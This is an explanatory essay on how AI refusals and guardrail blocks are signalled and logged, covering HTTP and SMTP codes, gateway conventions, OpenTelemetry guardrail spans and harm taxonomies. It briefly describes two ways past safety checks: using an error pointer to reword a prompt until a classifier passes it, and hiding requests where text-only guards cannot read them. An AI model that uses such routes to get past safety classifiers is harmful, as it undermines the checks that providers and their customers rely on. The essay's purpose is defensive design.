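A standard structure for the body already exists. Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal (2023), in *Problem Details for HTTP APIs*, defined a small JSON object (a set of named fields) that any web service can use to describe an error. Suppose a provider's input classifier blocks the engineer's question about how the malware survives a restart. The response might look like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
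Content-Type: application/problem+json

{
  "type": "https://ai.example.com/problems/policy-refusal",
  "title": "A usage policy check blocked this request.",
  "status": 403,
  "detail": "Questions about malware persistence need verified access.",
  "instance": "https://ai.example.com/refusals/8c41",
  "deciding_layer": "input_classifier",
  "policy_area": "cyber",
  "scope": "request",
  "pointer": "#/messages/6",
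  "access_url": "https://ai.example.com/verified-access"
}
```

The first five fields are standard:

- `type` is a web address that identifies the kind of problem, and programs must use it as the main identifier. It should lead to a page that explains how to fix the problem, although programs shouldn't fetch that page automatically. If the field is missing, the object adds no meaning beyond the status code.
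- `title` is a short summary for people. It stays the same each time the problem occurs, apart from translation.
- `status` repeats the HTTP code. It helps when a proxy has changed the real code on the way, or when a log kept only the body.
- `detail` explains this particular occurrence and should help the client correct it.
- `instance` identifies this occurrence, so the engineer could quote it if she disputes the block.

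The other five are extensions. No standard defines their names, and a real service would choose its own. Clients must ignore extensions they don't recognize, so a provider can add more later.

"Problem Details for HTTP APIs" (Nottingham et al.) says programs should not parse `detail` for information, because reading extension fields is less error-prone. Anthropic's explanation text, which changed within months, is an example of text that programs should not parse. In the sample, the agent reads the extension field `policy_area` and shows `detail` to the engineer.

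The rule about unknown extensions covers new fields but not new values, such as a policy area that the provider adds later. Keeping `type` general is one safeguard, because an older program can then at least identify the response as a policy refusal.

With the `pointer` field, an agent would know which turn to remove, which it cannot learn from Anthropic's signal. Nottingham and colleagues give an example with invalid form data, in which a pointer locates an age of 42.3 that should have been a whole number. In a policy refusal, however, a malware author could use the pointer to find the sentence that triggered the classifier and rewrite it until it passed. The standard warns that error details can help attackers, so a provider might reasonably return the pointer only to verified customers.

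AI companies don't have to use this format. Its specification advises services that already have a suitable error format to keep using their own. It also sets up a public registry of problem types, which excludes types specific to one vendor. A "policy refusal" type could enter the registry only if someone published a specification that several companies could use, though it wouldn't have to be a formal standard.

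### Email's three-part codes

SMTP, the protocol that mail servers use to pass messages along, had too few codes for its errors. Vaudreuil (2003), in *Enhanced Mail System Status Codes*, counted about 12 that were useful in delivery reports, each covering several errors. He added a second code made of three numbers, called class, subject and detail.

In the email status code 5.7.1, the 5 means a permanent failure, the 7 means that security or policy caused it, and the 1 means that the sender isn't authorized to send to that destination. A code that starts with 4 means the failure is temporary, so sending the same message later may work.

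Vaudreuil defined a "permanent" email failure as one that resending the message in its current form probably won't fix, so someone must change the message or the destination before it can be delivered. This describes many AI refusals well. After a refusal, an engineer can change the message by rewording her question, or change the destination by sending it to another model.

The middle number also suggests who can fix the problem. Vaudreuil assigned mailbox problems to the recipient, system problems to the destination's administrator, and policy problems to the sender, the recipient or both.

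Mail servers put the new three-part code next to the old basic one. Egressif's guide to mail errors gives the example "452 4.2.2" for a mailbox over its quota. The sending server uses the basic code, 452, to decide whether to retry, and the three-part code gives the reason for the failure.

A mail program that doesn't recognize the last number must still report the subject, and if it doesn't recognize the subject, it must report the class. An unknown code such as 5.7.99 would still mean a permanent policy failure. Anthropic's flat list of categories has no such fallback. When "frontier_llm" appeared, an older program could tell from the stop reason that it had a refusal, but it couldn't tell from the new category what the subject was or whether to retry.

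Vaudreuil also provided a code, X.7.0 (the X stands for any class), that a server can use when security rules prevent it from describing the problem further. An AI provider could use a similar value for refusals it has decided not to explain. Anthropic's null can't serve this purpose because it means only that the refusal fits no named category.

At first the scheme had no registry, and people began to define the same codes differently. A 2006 standard used X.7.8 for a missing trust relationship between two servers, while a 2007 standard used it for invalid login credentials. An administrator has to fix the first problem, but the user can fix the second by retyping a password. *A Registry for SMTP Enhanced Mail System Status Codes* (Hansen and Klensin, 2008) created a registry to prevent such conflicts and moved the trust problem to X.7.14.

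Hansen and Klensin also registered codes that the industry already used without a published specification. One was X.7.13, for a disabled account. They distinguish it from an ordinary login failure because the user has to contact an administrator, and retyping the password won't help. AI providers need to make the same distinction between a blocked request and a suspended account.

Vaudreuil defined eight email status codes for security and policy in 2003. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) Enhanced Status Codes Registry* (2008) listed 31 such codes by its December 2024 update. Many of the additions concern authentication, and none refers to a topic such as malware or biology. AI services could borrow the structure and the registry process, but they would need their own list of topics.

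### Whether a refusal is a success or an error

The best argument for returning a refusal as a success comes from streaming. HTTP allows exactly one final response per request, and the server sends the status code before the body. If an output classifier stops the malware report halfway through, the engineer's agent has already received a 200. The model has also run by then, and the customer may have to pay for it. Anthropic returns every classifier refusal as a 200, so client software can use one check for refusals before and during output.

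However, the IETF defines the success class as covering requests that the server successfully received, understood and accepted, and a provider that blocks a prompt hasn't accepted it. WorkOS, which sells login software, argues against returning errors inside a 200 response because client libraries, proxies and monitoring tools all rely on the status code, so a dashboard can show complete success while nobody can log in.

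A company can correct its own dashboard by counting stop reasons as well as status codes, but it has less control over a ready-made proxy that reads only the status. The streaming argument is harder to answer because a server cannot change a status code it has already sent.

Some developers also worry that if a refusal is returned as an error, generic retry code will resend the request. Many client libraries automatically retry after a 429 or a 5xx code, because they assume the problem is temporary, but not after a 403. The risk of retries is therefore a good reason to avoid 429 and 500 for refusals, but a weak reason to avoid errors altogether.

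Relying on an error code to report blocked answers can leave streamed answers unchecked. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway add-on that checks the model's complete answer and replaces it with a 403 if the answer breaks a rule, but doesn't check streamed answers. If the engineer's company turned on streaming to make its agents feel faster, it would lose this check. Redpanda instead evaluates streamed output in batches as it arrives and records the outcome in the trace, a log of how the system handled the request.

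The sensible rule is to return a 403 when a refusal comes before any output and to report a later refusal in the stream's final event. Client software would then need two checks, but both could read the same object. The extra check is a small burden compared with leaving streams unchecked or having a dashboard that shows no refusals.

### Gateways that invented their own codes

The software company WSO2 uses an error code that appears in no standard. Its AI gateway returns 446 when a guardrail blocks a request or an answer, according to WSO2's *Guardrail Error Response*. WSO2 argues that other software needs a clear signal when a model returns a technically valid 200 response whose content breaks an organization's rules.

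WSO2 kept the same error code but changed the response body. The older default put "Status report" in the `type` field and "Runtime Error" in `message`, and named the guardrail only in a sentence of description. The newer default puts the kind of guardrail in `type` and makes `message` an object containing the guardrail's name, the action, the reason and the direction (request or response). The new body is much better, but a program that displayed `message` as text would now receive an object. The manual for version 4.5.0 documents both formats on different pages.

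The human-readable reason also changed between editions of WSO2's *Regex Guardrail*, a page about blocking text that matches a pattern. One edition shows the reason as "Violation of regular expression detected," while another refers to an "applied regex pattern." The `type` value is "REGEX_GUARDRAIL" in both, so a program should check `type` rather than the wording of the reason.

Portkey, another gateway company, also uses 446 for a blocked request. If a check fails but the customer hasn't set the gateway to block, Portkey returns 246 along with the answer. Under the rule for unknown codes, a client that doesn't recognize 246 treats it as 200, which is safe for the user but hides the warning. Portkey also lists 412 for an exhausted budget, although in HTTP that code means a condition in the request's headers was false. A 408, 412 or 429 can come from either Portkey or the AI provider, so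 the code doesn't identify which of them produced the error.

Neither invented code has official status. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry*, as updated in September 2025, lists 432 to 450 and 227 to 299 as unassigned, so the IETF could later give 446 a different meaning. Registering it for guardrails would require IETF review, and the IETF prefers codes that could apply to any kind of web resource. Informal use can also make a number unavailable. So many developers deployed 418 as a joke that the IETF reserved it and, for now, can't assign it to anything else.

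*EnkryptAI Guardrails* describes an add-on for the open-source LiteLLM gateway. When the guardrail finds a violation, the gateway returns HTTP 500. This is a poor choice because 500 means an unexpected server failure, so retry software is likely to resend the request. The explanation is a plain string, and in LiteLLM's example it repeats the email address that the guardrail caught. A company that logs its errors would then store the personal data it was trying to keep out.

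MuleSoft returns 403 for a policy violation. If the guardrail service fails, it returns 503, the code for temporary unavailability, unless the customer has chosen to let unchecked traffic through. The engineer's agent could therefore retry after a 503 and stop after a 403. MuleSoft's headers also give the action, the phase (request or response) and one or more reasons, such as "denied_topic" or "pii" for personal data.

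The wording inside these responses also doesn't indicate whether they count as successes or errors. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* returns the value "GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED" with a 200, and WSO2 returns the same value with a 446. A program that relies on the status would treat the first as a success and the second as an error.

### JSON-RPC codes for denied tool calls

Agents often call tools through JSON-RPC, a format for asking another program to run a function. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools, uses it. A JSON-RPC error has a numeric code, a message and an optional `data` field. When JSON-RPC travels over HTTP, the error often arrives in a response with status 200, the HTTP code for success, so a monitor that reads only HTTP codes can miss it.

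A gateway that guards tool calls may return -32001 for a denial. The JSON-RPC specification reserves -32000 to -32099 for errors that each server defines, so the code has no shared meaning. As of 2025, MCP's TypeScript library used -32001 for a request timeout, and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, used it for a task the server couldn't find. If the engineer's policy engine returned -32001 because she isn't allowed to run the sample, her agent might wait and retry as though the tool were slow. The `data` field can prevent this mistake if it contains a refusal object like the one in the sample response and the agent reads it before acting on the code.

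### Dividing the report between status and body

A useful test for a status code is whether a program not designed for AI would behave safely after reading it. The code can indicate whether the request failed, which side seems responsible, and whether to resend it, but not which classifier acted or which topic caused concern. Adding new codes wouldn't help, because older clients would treat them as 400 or 200. The table applies this test to the engineer's work.

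| What happens | Suitable status | What the body must add |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocks her question before any output | 403 | Deciding layer, policy area and next step |
| A classifier stops the answer midway | 200, already sent | The refusal itself, in the final event |
| The model declines in prose | 200 | A marker that the text is a refusal |
| The provider suspends her organization | 403 | Who is suspended, and until when |
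| The guardrail service is down and the gateway blocks everything | 503 | That nobody made a policy decision |
| A gateway masks card numbers in the answer | 203 | What it masked |
| A policy engine holds a tool call for approval | 202 | Where to check for the decision |

The last two codes already exist, and AI gateways could use them. The IETF defines 203 for a successful response whose content a proxy has changed, which describes masking better than Portkey's 246 would. A 202 means the server has accepted a request but not finished processing it, and may still disallow it later. The IETF advises the server to point to a page where the client can check progress. An agent that received a 202 could work on another part of the report while a colleague decided whether to let the sample run.

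## Identifying the layer that made the decision

A log can reliably identify the layer that refused a request only if the layer's name is recorded at the time of the refusal. The evidence may be lost later, for example if a gateway replaces the original error with its own or a client library merges several reasons into one.

Rerunning a request may not reproduce the decision if a classifier made it. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026), a study of coding agents, found that OpenAI's cybersecurity check stopped some attempts at a task but not other, identical attempts. The provider may also have updated the classifier in the meantime. Fixed rules are easier to check afterwards. The gate in *RuntimeTickets* uses no model, and rerunning it on the saved records of 246 agent runs reproduced all 3,009 of its decisions. This was possible because the gate had recorded each decision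 and the facts behind it.

### One guard's share of the refusals

If nobody records the deciding layer, a company can badly misjudge what its safety tools do. Suppose it puts a screening classifier, or guard, in front of a model, and the combined system refuses 62 of 100 harmful prompts. The company might credit the guard with all 62. *0%, 45%, or 99%*, published in August 2026, measured how many of a system's refusals really came from the guard:

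share = guard / (guard + model)

In this formula, "guard" is the number of prompts the guard blocked, and "model" is the number of remaining prompts that the model refused. No prompt counts twice, because a prompt that the guard blocks never reaches the model.

The guard returned the same fixed sentence every time it blocked a prompt, so the researchers counted any response identical to that sentence as a block. Matching on similar wording would have counted some of the model's own apologies as blocks. A second AI model then judged which of the other responses were refusals. Both counts came from stored responses, so a company can apply the method to old test results.

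The researchers tested one text guard with two openly available models, using 100 prompts for each combination of conditions.

| What the guard received | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only placeholder text, with the request in a part of the input the guard can't read | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The text as the sender wrote it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind that text | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

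In one of the middle cases, the guard blocked 28 prompts and the model refused 34, so the guard accounted for 45% of the 62 blocks and refusals.

Only the cases in the first two rows can occur in a deployed system. The last row describes a test in which the evaluator gives the guard a plain version of the request, which a deployed guard would never receive. The rate of harmful answers was 1% in that test, compared with 25–48% when the guard read the text as sent. A customer who saw only the 1% figure would greatly overestimate how well the guard works.

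Two systems can also look similarly safe for different reasons. When the request was in a part of the input that text guards can't read, a system with a guard that could read everything refused 100 of 100 prompts, and a system with a text-only guard refused 91. The first guard was responsible for 99 of its system's refusals, and the text-only guard for none. The difference was obvious with a more permissive model, which gave harmful answers to 60% of the prompts without a guard, 2% with the guard that could read everything, and 59% and 61% with two text-only guards.

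The share measures the refusals a system emits, not how much harm the guard prevents. A system whose guard has a 0% share may still be safe because the model refuses everything harmful. A guard with a 99% share may mostly block prompts that the model would have refused anyway, since each refusal is attributed to the first layer that refuses. A company also has to test the model without the guard to find out what the guard adds. The formula excludes answered prompts, so a guard that blocks every prompt, including harmless ones, would score 100%.

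The formula needs only two terms because the researchers ran these models themselves, with no provider's classifier in between. The engineer's company has more layers. It knows exactly what text its own gateway returns, but it depends on stop reasons and error codes for the provider's layers. When the researchers tested commercial models, they counted empty responses as refusals to allow for filtering by the provider. That is reasonable for measuring safety, but it can't show whether the provider's filter or the model refused.

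### When several rules refuse at once

A layer can refuse a request for more than one reason. Suppose the engineer's agent tries to upload the malware sample to an outside analysis service. Her company's policy engine might block the upload because the service isn't on the approved list, the file contains customer data and the team has used up its daily upload limit. The engine could record these reasons in three ways.

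| What the engine records | Entry in the log | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first reason | Unapproved service | The engine can stop checking early | The result depends on the order of the checks, and the agent may fix one problem only to run into the next |
| The most severe reason | Customer data | A reviewer sees the most serious problem immediately | The rules need a common severity scale, and the agent doesn't learn about the other problems |
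| All reasons | All three | The agent can fix everything before it tries again | The engine has to run every check, and reasons outnumber refusals in the totals |

Recording the most severe reason is especially difficult across vendors, because a "high" from Azure and a "high" from Bedrock measure different things.

*RuntimeTickets* uses a fixed procedure to choose one primary rule when a request fails several. Its gate checks the data an agent sends out while using a Skill, an add-on package of instructions and scripts that may come from a stranger. The ticket for each task sets rules on who may receive the data, whether the content passes a validation check and how much the agent may send. The primary rule is the first failed rule in a fixed order that leaves out validation. Validation is primary only if the request fails no other rule. The researchers chose this procedure in advance, so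 they couldn't adjust it to suit the results.

The table breaks their 1,473 refusals down further, with the 675 under ticket rules in its last four rows.

| Primary reason | Refusals |
|---|---|
| The host program never granted the permission | 798 |
| The host granted the permission, but the ticket left it out | 206 |
| The content failed validation | 395 |
| The gate couldn't read the content | 1 |
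| The amount exceeded the ticket's limit | 73 |

Readers could easily misinterpret these totals without knowing the procedure. Validation is the primary reason only when no other ticket rule refused, so valid content would have been enough to get those 395 requests through. The 73 requests over the limit may include some that also failed validation, so a higher limit might not have let all of them through.

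The gate also stops early if no permission in the ticket covers a request. It records this and doesn't apply the other rules. That happened with 1,004 of the refusals (the 798 and the 206), about two-thirds of the total, so the tally can't show how many of those requests also contained content that would have failed validation.

The engineer's company would do best to store every reason the engine found, mark the checks it skipped, and choose one primary reason by a published rule. Her agent could then use the full list to correct the upload, and the company's monthly totals would count each refusal once, under its primary reason. A skipped check needs its own value because a blank could be mistaken for a pass.

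This works only for checks within one layer. If the provider's input classifier blocks a prompt, the model never runs, so no log can show whether the model would have refused too.

### Refusals that look like failed work

If software doesn't record which layer made the decision, it can misclassify a refusal as poor work by the model. Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of three levels of security restriction, for 9,612 trials in total, and an automatic checker scored each result.

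The AI providers' own safety checks interfered with 98 of these trials, all involving models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The checks ended 73 trials, 70 of which counted as failures. On a scoreboard that shows only passes and failures, these 70 would look exactly like trials in which the agent wrote bad code.

| Model | Trials flagged | Trials ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 39 |
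| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 2 |

Much of the difference between the vendors came from how each signaled a refusal. OpenAI's check cut off the stream, so its harness reconnected and tried again, and 25 of the 43 flagged trials ran to completion. Of those, 23 passed. Anthropic's refusals arrived as ordinary successful responses, so the routing software didn't retry them, and every flagged trial ended at the refusal. The table therefore can't show which vendor's classifier was more likely to give a different result on a second attempt.

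Refusals had little effect on overall scores. With no security restrictions in place, they caused failures in 1.3% of the affected models' trials and lowered no model's success rate by more than 2.2 percentage points. But all 98 flagged trials came from 16 tasks, and four of them accounted for almost half. Every Claude model in the study refused one protein-design task. Refusals would cause far more trouble than average for a security team or a biology lab whose daily work resembles those 16 tasks.

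Knowing which layer ended a trial isn't always enough to explain why it failed. Of the 70 failures, 19 were on tasks that the researchers' security restrictions had already made impossible under at least the strictest setting. At most 51 could have succeeded without the provider's intervention.

When Claude Fable 5's classifiers declined a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the agent received what looked like a normal response. Opus 4.8 handled 29.9% of the requests sent to Fable 5. The researchers knew this because their gateway recorded which model answered each request. Without that record, they would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

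The researchers' own security restrictions were just as hard for an agent to recognize, because the errors they produced didn't mention a policy. If an agent tried to reach a forbidden website, it received a bare 403 error, which could equally have come from the website. If it tried to write to a protected folder, it received an ordinary operating-system error.

The researchers counted these blocked actions using both logs from the enforcement software and signs of denial in the agents' transcripts, and they kept the two kinds of evidence separate. Many transcripts were too long to store in full. An incomplete transcript can show that a block happened but can't rule one out, so the researchers excluded more than a third of all trials from this count. A company searching old transcripts for refusals would have the same problem, and its longest agent sessions would be the most likely to have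 gaps.

### What a trace can record today

A trace records how a system handled one request, and it can store the deciding layer's name next to the action that the layer stopped. It is made up of spans, which each describe one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. A span has a name, a start and end time, and labeled details called attributes, and it can have a parent span. In the engineer's case, the parent might cover her agent's whole session, with child spans for each question to the model and each attempt to run the sample.

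OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common format for traces. Its *semantic conventions* are agreed names for spans and attributes that let software from different companies describe the same event in the same way. The conventions for generative AI include attributes for the model the caller requested, the model that answered and the reason generation stopped. If the engineer's agent requested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answered, the two model attributes would differ.

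The attribute for the AI provider is less dependable. According to *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of these attributes, many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and may pass them on to another company's model. Tracing software records the provider as best it can, but may get it wrong. If the engineer's gateway sends a request to another company in OpenAI's format and that company refuses it, the trace could show the refusal as OpenAI's.

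These attributes also don't cover the company's own guards. If the gateway's classifier stops the engineer's prompt before the model runs, there is no model stop reason to record. Kovrr's *OpenTelemetry and AI Governance* (2026) argues that the conventions leave out verdicts on policy compliance by design, because standardizing a verdict would require standardizing the policy behind it, and every organization has its own.

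Kovrr sells software that adds such verdicts to traces, so it has an interest in this division of labor. Its argument is sound for verdicts on whether an action was acceptable. But a trace can record that a particular guard applied a particular rule and refused, without agreement on whether the rule was good. HTTP similarly has a standard code for a refused request but no standard policy on what servers should refuse.

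### The proposed guardrail span

A proposal to OpenTelemetry would record this kind of event in a span called `apply_guardrail`. The table uses invented values to show what the span might contain for a block on the engineer's question.

| Part of the record | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | The component that made the decision | The company's input classifier |
| Target | What the component examined | The engineer's prompt |
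| Policy | The rule it applied | Malware questions need approval |
| Decision type | What it decided | Deny |
| Finding | A problem it detected | A question about surviving a restart |
| Category | The kind of problem | Malware |
| Severity | How serious the problem is | Medium |

The proposal's five decision types are allow, deny, modify, warn and audit. "Modify" would cover a gateway that removes card numbers and lets the request continue. "Warn" resembles Portkey's 246, which returns the answer even though a check failed. "Audit" presumably means that the guard records a concern without acting on it. None of these clearly fits a tool call that waits for a person's approval, so a company would have to record the pause another way.

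Recording "allow" decisions is useful because a guard that never refuses won't appear in a log that contains only refusals, so nobody can tell whether it ran. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, the text-only guards allowed all 300 inputs, harmful and harmless alike, when the request was in a part of the input they couldn't read. A log with 300 "allow" decisions, each with the same placeholder as its target, would have exposed the problem quickly.

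The target also helps an investigator find the source of a refusal. If the guard examined a tool's output, the suspicious text may have come from the malware rather than the engineer.

Separating findings from the decision lets a company record every reason for a refusal. A guard could deny the upload of the malware sample once and attach three findings to that decision. The company would then count one refusal and still see all three problems.

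Reviewers of the proposal disagreed about whether to use the word "guardian" or "guardrail". Vendors use "guardrail" differently. AWS uses it for a set of filters that a customer configures, while WSO2 uses it for a single check. "Guardian" is less familiar, but it more clearly means the component that decides. If a log uses both words, an analyst who searches for one may miss fields that use the other.

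By late November 2026, OpenTelemetry had not added the `apply_guardrail` span to its core list of nine standard names for AI operations, which includes "chat" and "execute_tool". However, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the gateway company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. On August 21, that repository had no official release, and its conventions were still marked as in development. The span's absence from the core list therefore doesn't show whether the new repository will adopt it.

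Developers can use `apply_guardrail` in their own traces before a decision is made, because OpenTelemetry allows a custom operation name when none of the standard ones fits. But the names may change, and Kovrr reports that OpenTelemetry renamed some of its AI attributes during 2026. A company should translate incoming names into its own internal ones, so that when a name changes it only has to update one translation table instead of every dashboard.

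### How Microsoft and NVIDIA record guard decisions

Microsoft has added the proposed span to the Python and JavaScript versions of its tracing software for AI agents. In the JavaScript version, developers must supply the target, decision, guardian, policy and details of the agent, and can also add the user's details and record security findings. Microsoft uses both of the disputed words. The Python class is called `ApplyGuardrailScope`, but its documentation refers to "guardian spans".

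Microsoft recommends making each guardian span a child of the operation it protects. One operation can have several guardian spans, which suits a system that runs guards one after another. If the engineer's prompt passes a check for personal data and then fails a check for malware, her trace would show an "allow" and a "deny" under the same model call, so an investigator could see immediately which guard stopped the request. But the model call needs a span even if a guard blocks the prompt and the model never runs, so a company that counts those spans to estimate its model use could overestimate it.

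NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source library for adding checks to AI applications, calls each check a rail and records it as a span. When a rail blocks a request, the library sets the attribute `rail.stop` to true on that rail's span. Other spans record the steps within a rail, such as a call to a model or to a service that detects attempts to bypass the rules. An investigator can use these spans to find which rail blocked a request and which steps ran before the block.

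But `rail.stop` only shows whether a rail stopped the request. Unlike the five decision types, it can't distinguish a warning from a change to the text. A company combining NVIDIA's traces with Microsoft's could safely translate a true value as "deny". A missing value is harder to translate because the rail may have allowed the request unchanged or modified it.

NeMo Guardrails also has two engines, which create their spans at different times. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* explains that the default engine, LLMRails, logs each request and builds the spans from that log after the request has finished. An experimental engine called IORails creates them while the request is running. Both use information from the time of the decision, so the default engine doesn't have to infer afterward which rail refused. But if the program crashes during a request, when an investigator most needs a trace, the default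 engine may never produce one.

The default engine also doesn't record whether a request used streaming. Some guards, such as MuleSoft's, don't check streamed answers, so if a harmful answer got through and the trace shows no block, an investigator can't tell from this attribute whether streaming was the reason.

Traces can expose private data too. OpenTelemetry warns that the attributes for prompts and answers are likely to contain sensitive information. NVIDIA has a separate setting that controls whether spans include message content. The engineer's company could leave the content out and still identify the deciding layer by recording the guard, the rule and the decision. A reviewer who needs the prompt could request it from a more secure store.

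None of these tools has access to the AI provider's internal systems. If Anthropic's classifier refuses the engineer's question, her company's software can create a guardian span when it receives the "refusal" stop reason, but it has to infer which component made the decision. The company should mark such a span as inferred, as Davidovich and colleagues did when they separated the blocks in enforcement logs from those they found in transcripts. If Anthropic later extends that stop reason to the model's own refusals, the company will know which old records to recheck.

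## Naming the policy area and the severity

Reviewers need to know what the rule was about and how serious the problem looked, as well as which layer made the decision. AI companies and researchers have published many lists of harms that refusal records could use. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) surveyed some of them, including one with seven subject categories and another with 66. Most of these lists cover requests that a model should refuse but not those it can't carry out. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found at least ten schemes in the datasets it examined, no two of them equivalent.

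### Five lists of harms

AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, tests how well chatbots resist harmful prompts. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe its 12 hazard categories in *AILUMINATE*. Three cover violent, nonviolent and sex-related crimes. The others are child sexual exploitation, sexual content, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, and specialized advice, which covers elections, finance, health and law.

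AILuminate evaluates one response to one prompt. MLCommons left out hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions, and gives bias as an example. AILuminate labels each response either "violating" or "non-violating". Its grades, which range from Poor to Excellent, apply to a whole chatbot. A chatbot graded Good produces between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system. A refusal record could therefore use the hazard names, but not the grades.

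AILuminate has no separate category for malware. Akka's *Hazard reference*, a manual for software that tags its safety tests with AILuminate hazards, puts hacking and cybercrime under non-violent crimes, along with fraud. Akka also includes the taxonomy's name in each code, as in "ailuminate:violent_crimes". This is good practice because another taxonomy may define the same words differently.

Meta's Llama Guard, the safety model that Cloudflare's gateway uses, has 14 category codes, S1 to S14. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, 13 of them come from an MLCommons taxonomy, and Meta added S14 for abuse of a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs for the model. Elections have their own category, S13, whereas AILuminate counts them as specialized advice. An unsafe verdict can list several category codes, separated by commas.

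The codes are more stable than their names. S4 is "Child Exploitation" in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* and "Child Sexual Exploitation" in Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, so a program should compare the codes, not the names. But the codes can also change meaning, because Meta lets developers rewrite the category descriptions in the prompt. Two companies may define S6, the code for specialized advice, differently.

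OpenAI offers a free moderation model with 13 categories. Six are broad (harassment, hate, illicit, self-harm, sexual and violence) and seven are narrower versions of these, such as "hate/threatening". Each category gets its own score, and one text can fall into several. Developers can have OpenAI score a request's input and output separately. The scoring covers the data a model passes to a tool and the data the tool returns, but not the tool's name or description.

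Unlike a refusal, a moderation flag doesn't stop the main model from answering, and the developer decides what to do with the scores. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so a company that counted every flagged output as a harmful answer would miscount some refusals.

Azure's four categories are broader, and they overlap. Microsoft lists bullying under hate, violence and self-harm. Its table of harm categories also includes "Task Adherence", which detects when an agent's actions don't match the user's instructions. This check concerns reliability more than harmful content.

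Mozilla's any-guardrail is a software library that lets developers call many different guards in the same way. Its *Taxonomy* page defines nine categories, including prompt injection, personal data, hallucination and off-topic answers. These categories describe what a guard looks for, not what it found in a particular request. Violence, sexual content, self-harm and crime all share the single category `content_safety`, which is too coarse for a reviewer. The taxonomy is useful for its separate fields, one for where a guard runs (on the input, the output or retrieved documents) and one for the form of its result, such as a yes-or-no verdict or a score.

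| Scheme | Size | What it judges | Can labels overlap? | Main gaps for a refusal record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 12 hazards | One response to one prompt | The verdict itself has no category | Severity, bias, long conversations |
| Llama Guard | 14 codes | A prompt or a response | Yes | Severity, a separate code for cybersecurity |
| OpenAI moderation | 13 categories | Input and output, separately | Yes | Severity, privacy, copyright, professional advice |
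| Azure | 4 harm categories with 4 levels each | A prompt or an answer | Yes | Non-violent crime, privacy, copyright, professional advice |
| any-guardrail | 9 categories | A guard's purpose | Yes | Severity, copyright, subjects within `content_safety` |

Some guards provide no category. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) notes that WildGuard, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, returns only three yes-or-no answers: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. If the engineer's company used WildGuard, the policy area in its records would have to stay empty or come from a second classifier.

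### The EU's statement of reasons

Online platforms such as social networks already have to explain their moderation decisions in a structured form. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law, requires a hosting service to send users a statement of reasons when it restricts their content or account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. Online platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public Transparency Database. The database separately records several facts that AI providers often combine in one code.

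| Field | What the platform records | What it could hold for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Whether it restricted the content's visibility, payments, the service or the account | One blocked request, or a suspended organization |
| Ground | Illegality or a breach of the terms, with the law or clause and an explanation | The provider's usage policy, or her own company's rule |
| Category | A subject from a fixed list, such as self-harm or intellectual property | Cybersecurity |
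| Automation | Whether software detected the content, and whether it made the decision fully, partly or not at all | A classifier blocked the request and no person reviewed it |

The engineer's agent could use the restriction field to distinguish the two meanings of OpenAI's "cyber_policy". Article 17 also requires the platform to say how long a restriction lasts, where relevant, and to explain how the user can contest it. The two automation fields separate fully automatic blocks from cases where software flagged the content and a person decided.

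Article 17 binds hosting services, which store user-provided information at the user's request. These include web hosts, social networks, marketplaces and app stores. Only online platforms, which also spread that information to the public, must report to the database, and most small companies are exempt from reporting.

The Act doesn't name AI assistants as a type of service, and an ordinary chatbot refusal fits Article 17 poorly. When a model declines to analyze malware, it withholds its own answer and doesn't remove anything the user stored. Some features of an assistant look more like hosting, such as a public gallery of user-built chatbots. If a social network removes an AI-generated picture that a user posted, it owes the user a statement of reasons, but that duty comes from the network's role as a host.

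ChatGPT's search feature might bring OpenAI under another part of the law. In 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for the feature, above the 45 million at which the Commission can designate a very large search engine. By the end of that year, the Commission hadn't designated ChatGPT or any other stand-alone assistant. Designation would require OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to society, but it wouldn't by itself make each refusal a decision under Article 17. AI providers can still copy the structure voluntarily.

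### A crosswalk for four requests

A *crosswalk* is a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy onto those of another. The one below covers four requests that a guard might refuse:

- the engineer's question about how her malware sample survives a restart
- a question about the largest safe dose of a painkiller
- a request to find a person's home address in leaked data
- a request for the full lyrics of a recent song

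| Scheme | Malware analysis | Dosage question | Leaked home address | Copyrighted lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Nonviolent crimes | Specialized advice, or suicide and self-harm | Privacy | Intellectual property |
| Llama Guard | S2 (non-violent crimes), perhaps also S14 if a tool runs the code | S6 (specialized advice) or S11 (self-harm) | S7 (privacy) | S8 (intellectual property) |
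| OpenAI moderation | "illicit" | **No match**, unless it suggests self-harm or illegal drugs | **No match**, unless it is part of harassment | **No match** |
| Azure's harm categories | **No match** | **No match**, unless it suggests self-harm | **No match**, unless it suggests stalking | **No match** |
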